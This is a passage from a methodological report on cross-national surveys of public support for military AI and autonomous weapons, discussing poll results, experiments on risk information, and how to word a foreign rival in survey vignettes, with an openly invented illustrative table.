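The direction is the same everywhere, and an American sample would have predicted it. But the two scenarios differ in purpose as well as human control, since one concerns attacks and the other defence. To isolate the effect of human control, researchers would have to describe a single weapon and randomly vary whether an officer approves each strike. The gap might then be larger, because people probably accept defensive systems more easily than offensive ones.

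Average support is also hard to compare between countries. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who gave no rating were more likely to object to lethal autonomy on principle, so the average French rating probably overstates French support. The high Chinese ratings may partly reflect the response style that Lundgren and Tallberg suspected in their own data. Only the British rating of the autonomous system falls below 4, the midpoint of the scale, but this does not necessarily mean that most publics accept such weapons.

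A 2018 Ipsos poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asked about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. In China, 32% supported their use and 60% opposed it, compared with 24% and 52% in the United States. Chinese respondents were more likely than Americans to take either position because fewer of them were undecided.

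Jungherr and colleagues also looked for attitudes that go with support for military AI. Within countries, people who expected AI to benefit society were much more supportive, by 0.45 points for each extra point on the benefits scale. Hawkish people were also more supportive. Trust in other powers mattered only in particular places:

- In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were more supportive.
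- In the United Kingdom and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were more supportive.
- Trust in China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States.

These correlations are small, at about 0.04 to 0.06 points of support for each point of trust, and they do not measure the effect of a message.

Surprisingly, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI. They suggest that such people may want their own country to have a dangerous technology that its enemies will also have. Yet in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, an article about the risk of war reduced support for military investment. The two studies covered different risks, but a campaigner who relied on the correlation would have expected the article to increase support.

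### An experiment on autonomous weapons

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment on autonomous weapons that Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied whether respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Earlier experiments had mostly used American respondents and often a terrorist enemy, which may have raised approval.

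Information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. This is the clearest evidence that a treatment about AI risk can work in a one-party state much as it does in the United States. In the seven-country conjoint, by contrast, a safety purpose barely affected Chinese choices. One possible explanation is that a specific danger, such as killing the wrong people, worries people who are relaxed about "AI harms" in general.

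The enemy's identity had no significant effect, but it could still have had a modest one. "An aggressive state" could also describe many countries, and a named state, such as Russia in a German survey, might have produced a stronger response.

### Naming a country or naming a role

Researchers repeating a vignette about a foreign rival can name the same country in every sample or describe a role, such as "your country's main rival". The first design measures reactions to a particular country, and the second measures reactions to a rival, whichever country that is. Suppose that people in four countries judge an agreement requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI systems. Some read that the United Nations leads it, and others that a named country or their country's main rival does. The table shows invented effects on support, in percentage points, compared with UN leadership.

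| Public | The United States leads | China leads | "Your country's main rival" leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +4 | −16 | −15 |
| China | −14 | +5 | −13 |
| Japan | −2 | −18 | −17 |
| India | +1 | −12 | −8 |

The columns with names can help a diplomat decide who should propose the agreement. With the four countries weighted equally, American leadership lowers support by 2.75 points on average and Chinese leadership by 10.25, so the United Nations is the safest choice. But both effects change sign between countries, so neither column supports a general claim about how publics respond to a foreign leader.

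The effect in the role column is negative in all four countries. If each estimate were precise enough, a sign-generalisation test would support the claim that people dislike agreements led by their main rival. Under the range assumption, researchers could extend that claim to a fifth country with a comparable rival, but they could not use it to predict responses to a Chinese proposal in a country that does not see China as a rival.

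The role also depends on whom respondents picture. In the democratic peace experiment, many Indians thought of Pakistan or China. If half the Indian sample pictures China, with an effect of −12 points, and half pictures Pakistan, with an effect of −4, the measured effect is:

0.5 × (−12) + 0.5 × (−4) = −8 points

Only the Chinese half is very informative about competition over powerful AI, because Pakistan has no leading developers. Researchers could ask which country people had in mind, but simply comparing those who pictured China with those who pictured Pakistan could mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

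In much of Europe, "your main rival" might suggest a country that matters less for AI. Germans and Finns trusted Russia far less than China in the nine-country survey, so many of them would probably think of Russia. They would then read an American vignette about losing the AI race to a rival as one about a military threat from a neighbour. "The country most likely to overtake yours in AI" would describe the intended role more precisely, though it would make little sense to people who think their country is already far behind.

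As a compromise, researchers could choose a named country for each role before the survey. Americans, Indians and Japanese would read about China, and Chinese respondents about the United States. The text would be concrete, and researchers could still analyse the results by role, provided they fixed the classification before seeing them.

Among these four countries, however, the rival would nearly always be China. Americans who reject a Chinese-led agreement may do so because China is a rival, a one-party state or a strong AI power. Adding an agreement led by Vietnam, another one-party state but not a leading AI power, would help to separate these reasons. If Americans disliked the Vietnamese-led agreement almost as much, rivalry over AI would be an unlikely explanation. If they disliked it much less, one-party rule alone could not explain their response to China.
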